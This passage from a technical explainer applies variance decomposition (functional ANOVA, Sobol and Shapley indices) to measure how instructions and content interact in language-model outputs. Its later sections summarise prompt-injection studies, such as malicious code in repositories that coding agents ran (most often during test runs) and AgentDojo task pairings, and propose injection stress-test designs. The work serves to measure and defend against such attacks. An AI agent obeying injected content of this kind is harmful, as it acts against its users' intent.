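Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 developed a decomposition for dependent inputs. It relies on hierarchical orthogonality, the weaker condition mentioned earlier, which lets the two main effects be correlated with each other but not with the interaction. With two inputs, the mean and main effects add up to the best additive fit to the scores, with each prompt weighted by how often it occurs, and the interaction is the difference between the scores and that fit.

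The variance now includes a covariance term:

Var(f) = Var(f_I) + Var(f_C) + 2 Cov(f_I, f_C) + Var(f_IC)

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, gave conditions under which this decomposition exists and is unique, and defined new indices from it. Each main effect gets one of the two covariances:

S_I = [Var(f_I) + Cov(f_I, f_C)] / Var(f)

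S_C = [Var(f_C) + Cov(f_I, f_C)] / Var(f)

S_IC = Var(f_IC) / Var(f)

The three indices sum to 1. With two inputs, the interaction share has no covariance term, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is still the fraction of the variance that no additive function can reproduce, but the variance is now measured on prompts as they occur in use.

In the summarise/translate table, both instructions score −4 when the document is clean. When it is injected, summarising scores 2 and translating scores −2. Suppose that 40% of prompts ask for a summary of an injected document, 40% ask for a translation of a clean one, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The usual formulas then give 60% of the variance for the instruction, 84% for the content and −44% for the interaction. The generalised indices are 27%, 65% and 8% respectively.

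| Score | Dependence | Interaction share with independent inputs | Remainder from the usual formulas | Generalised interaction share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I + C | Correlation 0.5 | 0% | −50% | 0% |
| I + C | Correlation −0.5 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| I × C | Correlation 0.5 | 100% | 20% | 36% |
| Summarise/translate | 80% of prompts in two cells | 17% | −44% | 8% |

The generalised share for I × C is well below 100% because the additive fit can use the correlation between instructions and content. The share describes the traffic correctly, but it is less informative about what the model would do with other combinations of instructions and content.

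A formula for two-by-two tables makes the same point. Let D be the four-cell comparison and p₁ to p₄ the proportions of prompts in the four cells. Hierarchical orthogonality makes each interaction entry inversely proportional to its cell's p, with alternating signs, and it follows that

Var(f_IC) = D² / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + 1/p₄)

With equal proportions this is D²/16, as before. If any one cell is very rare, its 1/p is huge and the interaction variance is close to zero, even if D is large. So a small interaction share in logged traffic may mean only that the combination that would reveal the interaction is rare.

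The generalised main-effect indices also have a drawback, because they can be negative. If f = I + 3C and the correlation is −0.5, the variance is 1 + 9 − 3 = 7, the instruction's index is (1 − 1.5)/7 = −7%, and the content's is 107%. Owen and Prieur object that an input with no effect on the function would score zero and so rank above an input that matters. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013), in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*, suggest reading each index in two parts. Here the instruction has a variance part of 14% and a covariance part of −21%, so the correlation more than offsets the instruction's own effect. They acknowledge that the choice of split can affect the conclusion and leave that problem open.

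For a long time the decomposition was also difficult to compute. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes that the general dependent case, unlike the independent one, had no closed-form solution. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact one for categorical inputs, such as a numbered list of instructions and a numbered list of contents. The method solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per combination of instruction and content. Ordinary computers can handle about 10,000 combinations, or 100 instructions by 100 contents. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* does the equivalent for continuous inputs within a bounded region, if their joint density is bounded above and away from zero.

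### Combinations that never occur

The proof by Chastaing and colleagues requires every combination of inputs to occur at no less than a fixed fraction of the rate expected under independence. Owen and Prieur describe this as a ban on holes, and point out that even correlated normal inputs violate it. Prompt traffic violates it too, because many combinations almost never occur, such as a news article with "fix this bug".

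Owen and Prieur's smallest example has only three of the four possible combinations. An additive function can match any three scores exactly. Ferrere and colleagues' method still works when combinations are missing, but the decomposition may no longer be unique, and they prefer the simplest one. Here, the simplest decomposition has no interaction, regardless of how the model would respond to the fourth prompt.

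Missing pairings of instructions and contents cause fewer problems when they follow the type of task. Suppose that 20 coding instructions can each come with any of 20 code files, and 20 editing instructions with any of 20 articles, but the two types never mix. If the pairings within each type are independent, the analyst can run a full grid for each type and average the two interaction variances, weighted by each type's share of traffic. This average exactly equals the generalised interaction variance. But the analyst can't tell whether a difference between the average coding and editing scores comes from the instructions or the contents.

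Another problem is that most documents appear only once in a raw log. As with the captioned photos, an additive function can then match every score, so the interaction share is zero for any model. The experimenter can take the frequencies from a log but still has to run new pairings of instructions and documents.

### Shapley effects

Another way to handle the overlap is to divide it equally. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, shares out what a team earns by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. If the team members are inputs and the earnings are explained variance, the results are called Shapley effects. For two inputs, Owen and Prieur's formula is

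Shapley effect of I = (1 + S_I − S_C) / 2

where S_I and S_C are the ordinary first-order indices. Shapley effects are never negative, sum to 1 and exist even when the traffic has holes.

Shapley effects can't measure an interaction, however. According to *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017), they divide whatever a group of inputs contributes through correlation and interaction among the individual inputs, which leaves no separate share for the combination. With a correlation of 0.5, each input gets 50% for both I + C and I × C, even though I + C has no interaction and I × C is purely an interaction.

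Shapley effects can also give credit to an input that has no influence. Suppose the content completely overrides the instruction, so the score depends on the content alone. An instruction with correlation ρ to that content still gets ρ²/2 of the variance, which is 12.5% when ρ is 0.5 and about 40% when ρ is 0.9. When each instruction is always paired with its own unique content, each input gets half of the variance, whatever the function is. Owen and Prieur defend that result as reasonable because either input predicts the output perfectly. The equal split is sensible as a measure of prediction, but it is a poor measure of which text the model followed.

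### Realistic alternatives

Conditional sampling keeps the instruction fixed and replaces the content with other content that occurs with the same instruction. Jansen's formula from the previous section gives the share of variance that the content explains beyond what the instruction predicts. For I + C with a correlation of 0.5, this share is 25%, the content's own region of the Venn diagram. The method measures how much the output would change if a request had come with another plausible document. Like any total index, the share includes the interaction as well as the content's own effect.

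A crossed design pairs every instruction with every content, which makes the two independent, so all the ordinary formulas hold again. But the grid then includes prompts that nobody sends, and these can dominate the result. Suppose that a judge gives the model 8 out of 10 for fixing code and 8 for summarising an article. When asked to fix the bug in an article or to summarise a code file as news, the model replies that something is missing and gets 1. The interaction then accounts for 100% of the variance over the full grid, even though the score is constant over the prompts that users send.

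In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied this problem in statistical models. A common way to measure an input's importance is to shuffle its values across cases and see how much worse the predictions become. If a medical dataset includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling produces records of pregnant men, and the model has to extrapolate to people unlike any in its training data.

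Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on data with a known answer, a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases, then shuffled one input at a time to rank the inputs by importance. When the inputs were independent, the rankings were correct for all three types of model. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the rankings for forests and neural networks put those two above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The rankings for linear models stayed correct. The error therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model, such as a language model.

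Hooker and Mentch suggest shuffling an input conditionally on the others or training a new model without it. Retraining a deployed language model isn't feasible, and the result would be a different model from the one being tested. Hooker and Mentch also wanted importance measures that reflect the true relationship in the data, so they counted a random forest's odd predictions in regions without data as errors. Someone testing a language model wants to know about the model itself. Its reply to a strange prompt is real behaviour that an attacker might exploit, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

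In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) developed ways to shuffle inputs without creating combinations that fall outside the data. One method transforms each input to follow a normal distribution, predicts it from the other inputs, shuffles only the prediction errors and reverses the transformation. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if correlations between the transformed inputs capture all the dependence between inputs. Another method generates "knockoffs", artificial copies of an input that keep its correlations with the others.

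In Hooker and Mentch's test, the correct conditional importance of the two correlated inputs falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Unrestricted shuffling did not reproduce this drop for linear models and neural networks, and it made the importance rise for random forests. Both restricted methods came close to the correct values for linear models and neural networks, but their results varied more for random forests. Two other measures, based on small steps in one input, still failed.

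The distortion was much larger in a regression on Boston house prices that included pairwise interactions. Unrestricted shuffling made residential zoning the most important variable, with a score of about 220. The score fell to 54 with knockoffs and to 0.72 with shuffled prediction errors. Borgonovo and colleagues also used SHAP, a popular method that explains single predictions by mixing inputs from different cases. For one house worth $8,800, the regression predicted a price of about −$1 million for one of the mixtures. The random forest was much less affected, so the size of the problem depends on how a model extrapolates.

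These methods shuffle prediction errors, which requires numerical inputs, so they can't be applied directly to text such as an email. The nearest equivalent for prompts is to swap documents only within the same type of task.

### Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition

Correlation is unavoidable inside a language model because each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) adapted Sobol indices to this setting in their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. They group the parts of each layer into attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which processes each position separately.

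The method runs a prompt, replaces one group's output at the last token with the same group's output from a donor prompt, and then continues the computation. The score is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. By Jansen's formula, the index for a group is half the mean squared change in the score, divided by the variance of the scores.

Donors come from the ten prompts most similar to the original in their score and in how strongly each layer contributes to it. This matching works like conditional sampling and is meant to keep the activations close to combinations the model really produces.

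Guo and colleagues compare each swap with a deletion that sets the group's output to zero. They tested GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on facts such as who owns Yahoo! Tech. The first layer's MLP had an index of 0.181 for swaps and 0.078 for deletions, so wrong information did more damage than missing information. This MLP ranked first of 24 groups by the swap index, but between 9th and 13th by three standard importance measures. An experimenter who masks an instruction or a document must also choose between replacing it and deleting it, and can't assume that both will give the same result.

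They also controlled whether the donor shared the original prompt's subject, its relation (such as citizenship), or neither. For the first MLP, the index was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 with the same subject and 0.081 with the same relation, so this group mainly carries information about the requested relation. The attention group in the tenth layer showed the opposite pattern, with its index falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject stayed the same. This resembles a separation of instruction from content, though the facts came from the model's memory, and an index for one group doesn't measure the interaction between subject and relation.

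How far can dependence push these indices from their ideal values? The ideal is the index that the group would have if all the groups' activations were independent. Guo and colleagues prove that the error is at most

(16 B ε_int + 3 ε_dep) / v₀

Here B bounds the size of the scores, and v₀ is a lower bound on their variance in the ideal case. The term ε_int measures how far a real swap is from a clean replacement of that group alone. The term ε_dep measures how much the variance and the effects of swaps would change if the groups became independent. Better matching reduces ε_int but does not change ε_dep. In a simulation with ε_int set to zero, the remaining error grew roughly in proportion to ε_dep.

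A true Sobol index can't exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat any estimate above 1 as a warning. The squared difference between the scores of two unrelated prompts from the same set averages twice the variance, which corresponds to an index of exactly 1. An index above 1 therefore means that swapping one group moved the score more than swapping the whole prompt would. This happened for 3 of the 72 combinations of group and task in GPT-2 small, all in the first layer. In one flagged case, the model gave the correct next word, "refining", a probability of 81% before the swap and ranked it 3,408th afterward. The Boston zoning variable would fail the same test, with an index of about 1.3 (half of 220, divided by the house-price variance of 84.3).

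An index below 1 can still be inaccurate. For I + C with a correlation of 0.5, substituting unrelated content gives an index of 0.33, while conditional sampling gives 0.25. Both are below 1, so neither triggers the warning. Guo and colleagues describe the check as a screen for some gross violations. Matching made little difference in their test on facts, where the index for the first MLP ranged from 0.124 to 0.189 with matched donors and was 0.167 with random ones. In a simulation designed to show the danger, the index rose from about 0.01 to more than 1 as the matching became looser.

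Guo and colleagues also tried reweighting, because matched donors shared a relation with the original prompt too often. They weighted each pair by its expected frequency under independence divided by its actual frequency. The index for the first MLP changed only from 0.181 to 0.197. Applying the same weights to correlated prompts could give an estimate for a crossed design. But as they note, reweighting cannot recover combinations missing from the data.

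### Traffic audits and stress tests

An audit of deployed traffic should use the joint distribution of instructions and contents in the logs, because its purpose is to measure how much interactions contribute to the outputs that users receive. In practice, the analyst can sort the traffic by type of task, cross instructions with contents within each type, and weight the results by how often each combination occurs in the logs. The analyst can oversample rare combinations that matter, such as those with injected documents, as long as they are weighted back down. The audit should report the generalised interaction share alongside the frequency of each combination.

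Past frequencies are a poor guide for a stress test because the attacker chooses the content. A crossed design suits a stress test because it gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones. To avoid absurd pairings, one can take realistic pairs of instruction and document from the logs and run each pair with no injection and with every injection on a list. The pair and the injection are then two inputs that are independent by design, so ordinary functional ANOVA applies.

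Chastaing and colleagues point out that when dependent inputs are grouped like this, the group's index doesn't show what each member contributes. If an injection works with some pairs and not others, the test can't show whether the instruction or the surrounding document made the difference. To find out, the experimenter has to cross those two as well, at least within each type of task. The test should also include mismatched pairs if an attacker could produce them, for example by hiding code in a news article that the model will be asked to summarise.

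## How much do the parts of a prompt interact in a model's output?

In published measurements, interactions between the parts of a prompt account for about a tenth to more than a third of the variance. No published study appears to have run the full decomposition on trusted instructions crossed with untrusted content. The closest studies vary other things, such as irrelevant words, worked examples, output formats and the wording of exam questions. They show how close language models are to additive and what makes them less so.

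### Irrelevant details

*Model Hypnosis* provides the most exact measurement. The prompt lists ten animals as the model's favourite things, then asks whether the model prefers the number 5 or the number 7. The experimenters chose two possible animals for each position, ran all 1,024 lists and recorded the exact log-odds of 5 against 7. They did this 16 times with new animals and averaged the results.

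In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, the main effects of the ten positions accounted for 87.3% of the variance. Interactions between pairs of positions brought the total to 96.8%, leaving 3.2% for interactions among three or more. In Llama-3.1-8B, main effects and pairwise interactions together accounted for 95.2%. The pattern was similar with lists of 12 and 14 animals, and with ten sentences that each had one paraphrase.

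Those figures are for ten inputs, but an instruction and its content are only two. If the ten positions are split into two groups of five and each group is treated as one input, the interaction share for Qwen2.5-7B is about 8%, averaged over all such splits. The other interactions are between positions in the same group, so they count as part of that group's main effect.

A broader test covered 16 models, four kinds of irrelevant detail (animals, paraphrases, typos and metadata) and three questions. For each combination, the experimenters fitted an additive formula to random prompts and used it to predict the log-odds for new ones. The median formula explained about 75% of the variance, with a range of roughly 30% to 99%. The unexplained 25% includes both interaction and errors in estimating the formula's coefficients, of which there are 2,000 with 200 animals and ten positions.

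In another test, which comes closer to changing an instruction, the experimenters ran the same 1,000 lists with the original sentence that introduces the animals and with 15 paraphrases of it. Rewording the sentence shifted the log-odds a great deal, but by about the same amount for every list. When they plotted the log-odds against the sum of the animals' separate effects, the slopes for the 16 wordings were nearly equal, between 0.44 and 0.48 in both models. The effects of the wording and the list were therefore close to additive. Equal slopes are weaker evidence than a variance share, though, because one animal's effect could grow under a new wording while another's shrank, leaving the slope unchanged.

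Many small additive effects can still add up to a different answer, so a low interaction share doesn't make a prompt safe.

### Contradictory examples and combined demands

Interactions are larger when parts of the prompt conflict. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, gave two models the sum "3+2=" after various instructions and examples. The instruction could be absent, helpful ("To do addition, add the two numbers"), contrary ("To do addition, subtract the two numbers") or a meaningless underscore. Ten worked examples, five right and five wrong, could each be present or absent. With eight options for the instruction, there were 8,192 possible prompts, and the researchers ran them all. They scored each prompt by comparing the probability of "5" as the next token with its probability after the sum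 alone.

A regression with a separate term for each instruction and each example explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Interactions therefore account for at most 28% and 23%. Part of that comes from interactions between pairs of examples, so the share from interactions between the instruction and the examples is smaller, by an unknown amount. Both models did worse when given wrong examples, but didn't always improve when given correct ones.

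In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) studied demands that often appear together in real prompts. Their prompts asked for code as plain text, JSON or XML; gave the model no persona, that of a generic developer or that of a senior expert; and expressed no urgency, moderate urgency or an emergency. They ran all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems and scored each by the percentage of problems solved.

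The interaction is the actual score with all three demands minus a predicted score, which is the plain prompt's score plus the change each demand made on its own. For GPT-4o-mini with JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency, the predicted score was 85.4% and the actual score was 73.2%, an interaction of −12.2 points. Averaged over the eight prompts with all three demands, the interaction was −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, −4.2 for GPT-4o, +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1. The analysis excluded a fifth model, o3-mini, because single demands raised its score by 20 to 30 points and left little room for further gains.

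This measure differs from the interaction in functional ANOVA because it starts from one baseline prompt and combines the three pairwise interactions with the three-way one. It is also sensitive to chance variation in the baseline score, which enters the calculation twice. If a model had solved three more problems with the plain prompt, all eight of its interactions would rise by 3.7 points, nearly enough to cancel GPT-4o's average interaction.

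Jadhav and colleagues don't report variance shares, but their results for GPT-4o-mini are detailed enough to put a lower bound on the share due to interactions. The average scores for each format, persona and level of urgency imply main-effect variances of 7.3, 0.5 and 2.2 (in squared percentage points), or 10 in total. These averages and the results for individual prompts imply that the total variance across the 27 prompts is at least 16, so interactions account for more than a third of it.

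On its own, the JSON format raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 73.8% to 79.3%. But averaged over all the personas and levels of urgency, the score was 75.4% with JSON and 78.1% without a format, so JSON must have lowered the score in some combinations. Because the effect changes direction, no change of scale can remove this interaction.

### Questions, wordings and judges

Exam benchmarks cross a fixed set of questions with different prompts, which resembles crossing contents with instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with four prompt wordings and three models. Differences between questions accounted for 79.9% of the variance, the interaction between question and model for 10.5%, and differences between models for 6.7%. All the terms involving wording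 together accounted for only 2.7%. In a refit on the log-odds scale, questions were still the largest component at 71.4%, and the wording terms rose to 6.1%.

These percentages are easy to misread, because they are shares of the variance of an average score and not of single answers. With N questions and V wordings, the variance of the average includes

(question variance)/N + (wording variance)/V + (question-wording interaction variance)/(N × V)

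Averaging over 200 questions and four wordings divides the variance from the interaction by 800, but the variance from the main effect of wording by only 4. If the two variances were equal before averaging, the interaction would contribute 1/200 as much as the main effect to the published total.

The distortion is severe in Messing's other example, in which three language models judged 141 replies from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and the interaction between reply and judge for 16.7%. Multiplying the first figure by 3 and the second by 423 converts them back to the scale of single ratings, where the interaction is about 54 times as large as the differences between judges. The judges were about equally strict overall, but they disagreed about which replies were unsafe.

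The correction matters less for MMLU. Even if the whole 2.7% were interaction between question and wording, that interaction's variance in single answers would be only 15% of the variance between questions in the same category.

The choice of wordings matters more. Messing excluded a fifth wording that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many replies were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of the wording terms from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding that wording is sensible for measuring knowledge, but someone testing whether a deployed prompt works would want to count such failures.

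According to Messing, rewordings that preserve the meaning explain nearly half of the variance in *Brittlebench* (2026), another study of benchmark prompts. This is consistent with the 2.7% because *Brittlebench* measures how much the result for each question varies across its rewordings. The *Brittlebench* figure therefore combines the main effect of wording with the interaction between question and wording. It also includes chance, since each prompt ran only once.

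*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports variances for single outputs from every combination of transcript, rating question, model and prompt. The interaction of model, prompt and rating question had a variance of 0.03. The interaction of all four factors had a variance of at most about 0.24. Each combination ran only once, so this figure also includes random variation.

### Interactions within the question

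A variance share doesn't show which words in the content respond to a change in the instruction. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* by measuring the log-odds of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions with different words masked. They calculated the effect of each group of words beyond the effects of the smaller groups inside it, then repeated the calculation with a slightly different template around the same question.

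In one example, the question is which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template lowered the effect of the pair "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61. But the effect of the group "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched to a wrong answer.

If template and question were additive, every group would have the same effect under both templates, so any change in a group's effect is an interaction between the two. In the models for which Qin and colleagues give a breakdown, about half of the sizeable effects reversed sign when a new template changed the answer, and at most 6.8% stayed similar. Most of the sizeable effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

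Effects were most stable for groups containing up to a third of the words and least stable for groups containing more than two-thirds. They were also more stable in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when prompts included worked examples, but the improvement was mostly in the small groups.

The effects of large groups may be unstable partly because the basic formula for a group of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so small unrelated changes in those scores can build up. Qin and colleagues also measure change relative to the size of each effect, which gives a small effect as much weight as a large one. Their results therefore can't be converted into shares of variance.

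The same is true of an earlier study that applied ANOVA to prompting choices. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) tested 1,536 combinations of factors, including the instruction template, the number and type of examples, the model's size and whether it had been trained to follow instructions. Accuracy on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, ranged from below chance to 67% for the large models.

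Weber and colleagues counted statistically significant interactions instead of measuring their size. Instruction quality had the largest main effect and also interacted with many other factors. Calibration, a correction for a model's bias towards certain answers, had eight significant interactions, while the number of examples had few or none. These counts show which choices are risky to test in isolation. But a tiny interaction can be significant with enough data, and some of the interactions involve the model rather than two parts of the prompt.

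### Why the shares differ

| Study | What varied | Output score | Main effects | Interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Model Hypnosis*, Qwen2.5-7B | Ten irrelevant animals | Log-odds | 87% | 13% |
| Messing, MMLU | Questions, wordings, models | Average accuracy | 87–89% | 11–13% |
| Lauziere and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | Instructions, right and wrong examples | Adjusted probability | At least 77% | At most 23% |
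| Lauziere and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Instructions, right and wrong examples | Adjusted probability | At least 72% | At most 28% |
| Jadhav and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Format, persona, urgency | Problems solved | Under two-thirds | Over a third |

The rows aren't a ranking because they use different scales and different models. They also cover different kinds of factors, which would produce different shares even within one model.

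The effects of weak cues, such as animal names, should be nearly additive because any smooth function is close to a straight line over a small enough range. If all the cues become half as strong, main effects shrink by half but pairwise interactions shrink to a quarter. Variance scales with the square of an effect, so the share of variance due to interactions falls to about a quarter of what it was. The 13% interaction share for irrelevant animals is therefore a poor guide to the share for strong inputs, such as a new task or an injected command.

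Paraphrasing an instruction is meant to leave the task unchanged, so its main effect is usually small, and much of its influence may depend on the question it accompanies. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) crossed descriptions of shoppers with two wordings of the system prompt and had a model infer what each shopper would pay. Rewording the instruction produced a standard deviation of $5 or less in all but one price tier, while swapping the description for another of the same kind of shopper produced one of up to $95. An analyst who varied instructions only by paraphrasing them could conclude that instructions hardly matter.

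Conflicting demands in a prompt can change the effects of its other parts. A wrong sum may do little damage among five correct ones but a lot on its own. A request for JSON affects how the model writes code, and the result depends on the prompt's other demands.

Some tasks also leave more room than others for a prompt to affect the output. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) compares replies produced under the same system prompt, a cloned one or an unrelated one. The choice of prompt explained 42.9% of the variance in the similarity of the replies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions, but only 1.7% on MMLU, where many questions have one standard answer. The analysis has a single factor, so it can't separate interactions from the rest of the variance.

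### Instructions crossed with untrusted content

Some security studies have crossed instructions with untrusted content without decomposing the variance. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) gave 11 models 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, under ten system prompts, and had the models decide whether to follow the link in each email. The design is fully crossed and the content is untrusted, but this is not prompt injection, because the phishing emails try to deceive a human reader and contain no instructions for the model.

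GPT-4o-mini let through from under 1% to 97% of phishing emails, depending on the system prompt. The prompt and the email interact if the prompt changes how well the model tells phishing from legitimate emails. The range alone doesn't prove this, because a prompt that makes the model block every email also stops all phishing. If a prompt increases the blocking rate by the same amount for both kinds of email, the change is purely a main effect of the instruction.

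Litvak's results contain a clear interaction of this type, in which the benefit of an instruction depended on the email. Some prompts included an instruction to check whether the sender's domain matched the link. With the best of these prompts, the model caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But when attackers had registered a matching domain, the detection rate with such prompts fell by up to half.

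Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with prompt injection in *Beyond the Payload*. They placed malicious code in 20 software repositories, in two ways, and gave a coding agent four tasks, each worded in four styles, with three sets of additional rules. They ran each of the 1,920 combinations once. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% when it was to set up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. The success rate varied less with the style of wording, from about 19% to 26%.

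Zhu and colleagues analysed the results with main effects and an additive logistic regression, and did not report an interaction share. All their repositories were poisoned, but the attack's success rate on clean ones would be zero because there would be no attack to follow. If half the repositories had been clean, then based on the success rates for running tests, adding a feature and fixing a bug, the content would account for about 50% of the variance, the task for 25% and their interaction for 25%.

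This estimate is rough. It uses success rates averaged over repositories, so it can't detect an interaction between a task and a particular repository. It can be calculated only on the probability scale, because a rate of zero has no finite log-odds. It also leaves out project setup, because the malicious code was in a configuration file for that task and in a test file for the other three, so comparing them would mix the effect of the instruction with the effect of the content. The same problem affects Zhu and colleagues' explanation that agents inspect configuration files but simply run test files. The task and the file changed together, so we can't tell from the data which one made the agent more careful.

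Much of the data for a proper decomposition may already exist. AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, pairs legitimate user tasks with injected tasks and records whether the attack succeeded for each pair. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to evaluate 13 models in four settings: banking, Slack, travel and office work. Averaging the pairs into one success rate per model and setting discards information about how the tasks interact. With the full table of pairs, an analyst could calculate how much of the variation in attack success comes from the user's task, how much from the injected task and how much from their interaction. With only one run per pair, the interaction estimate would also include random variation.

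## Can the interaction be found inside the model?

When a model's weights are public, an analyst can decompose its internal activations as well as its output. Researchers have used this approach to find the depth at which an interaction appears. They have also found that the size of an interaction inside a model poorly predicts its effect on the output.

### Layers and activations

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector after a given layer is called the token's activation at that layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the final activation is the sum of the starting vector and every layer's update. The model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the last token's final activation,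 so researchers usually study the last token.

In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the instruction comes before the content, the activations of the instruction's tokens are the same whatever content follows, so the interaction there is exactly zero. The interaction can appear only from the first token of the content onwards.

Functional ANOVA works on activations the same way it works on single scores, except that average squared length replaces variance. Arora and colleagues prove that the average squared lengths of the terms add up to the total.

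The questions and reports about Lisbon and Oslo show how the interaction share can change between layers. Let q be 1 if the question is about Lisbon and −1 if it is about Oslo, and define r the same way for the report. Suppose an early layer's activation is (q, r), which is additive. A later layer adds a third coordinate, q × r, which is 1 when the question and report match and −1 when they don't. The interaction then makes up a third of the activation's average squared length. If the log-odds of "yes" are three times the third coordinate, the interaction share of the output is 100%.

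If the third coordinate were a tenth as large and the model multiplied it by 30 instead of 3, the output would be the same, but the interaction share of the activation would fall from 33% to 0.5%. If the coordinate kept its original size but the model didn't use it, the share would stay at 33% but the interaction would have no effect on the output. To learn which case applies, an experimenter has to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

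### Growth with depth

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* includes a simple test with small models trained from scratch. Each training sequence followed one of several hidden sets of rules, which gave the probability of each possible next token given the current one. Predicting the next token therefore required combining the rules with the current token. The interaction's share of the variance due to these two factors rose from under 0.1% in the first of the model's six layers to 0.4%, 1.9%, 12.5%, 42.0% and 51.2% in the next five. In another experiment, the sequences were rolls of a biased die. The current roll doesn't affect the next one, so the model didn't need to combine it with which die was being rolled, and the interaction's share never exceeded 1.3%.

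Models trained on ordinary text show a similar rise. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, in six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They split each word's average activation in each role into a word effect, a role effect and an interaction. The interaction was below 1% before the first layer and reached 10% to 24% deeper in the models. For nouns used as subjects or objects, it reached 5% to 9%.

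The surrounding sentences add noise to these averages, much as chance adds noise to repeated replies. Houghton and colleagues therefore split each word's occurrences into two halves, estimated each component in each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates, in which independent noise cancels on average.

They also trained small networks on artificial languages with no interaction between word and role. Networks with a nonlinear step represented an interaction anyway. In the widest networks, its median share of the variance was 0.6%, but it was statistically distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A small interaction in a model's activations may therefore come from how the network computes rather than from what the task requires.

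A classifier distinguished noun uses from verb uses with up to 94% accuracy when given only what remained of the activations after removing the word effect and the shared role effect. The activations therefore contain this information, but Houghton and colleagues did not intervene on them, so their results don't show whether the models use it.

### A puzzle with three months

Arora and colleagues did intervene on a model, using the conference puzzle from the section on functional ANOVA. The correct completion is the third month, C, plus the gap between the first two, A and B. They ran all 1,728 combinations of months in ten versions with different names, days and words for the event. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. It ranked the correct month first 62% of the time and in its top three 85% of the time. The main tests use top-three accuracy, which would be 25%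 if the model guessed randomly among the months.

Information about the gap can appear only in the interaction between A and B, because neither alone provides any. Similarly, information about the answer can appear only in the three-way interaction.

To test whether the A–B interaction reflects the gap, one can group its vectors by gap, replace each vector with its group's average and calculate what share of the total squared length remains. This share is 100% if the interaction depends only on the gap, and about 9% for random vectors. Arora and colleagues define the measure with a Fourier transform and prove that the two definitions are equivalent.

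In the middle layers, the gap strongly organised the A–B interaction. Its share of the squared length peaked at layer 15 and began to fall around layers 17 and 18. At the same depth, the three-way interaction grew sharply and its vectors began to cluster by the correct answer. The B–C and C–A interactions were also strongly organised by their own gaps, though the solution doesn't require either interaction.

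Arora and colleagues then ran two kinds of test on the last token's activation. In a removal test, they subtracted one interaction at one layer and let the rest of the model run as usual. In a retention test, they kept only the mean and one interaction.

| Interaction | After removing it | After keeping only it and the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A–B | Accuracy falls most around layers 15–17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17, then falls sharply |
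| A–B–C | Accuracy falls sharply after layer 17 | In later layers, accuracy is higher than in the unmodified model |
| B–C or C–A | Little change at any layer | About the same as keeping the mean alone |

Retention tests can mislead because the tokens for the three months remain intact, so later layers can read them again and the model can answer correctly even if the experimenter erases everything useful from the last token. Arora and colleagues measured this recovery by keeping only the mean. Before layer 17, keeping the three-way interaction gave about the same accuracy as keeping only the mean, so good accuracy at those layers was not evidence that the model was using the interaction.

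The improvement in later layers was unexpected. Arora and colleagues suggest that the discarded terms may interfere with the last steps of the calculation.

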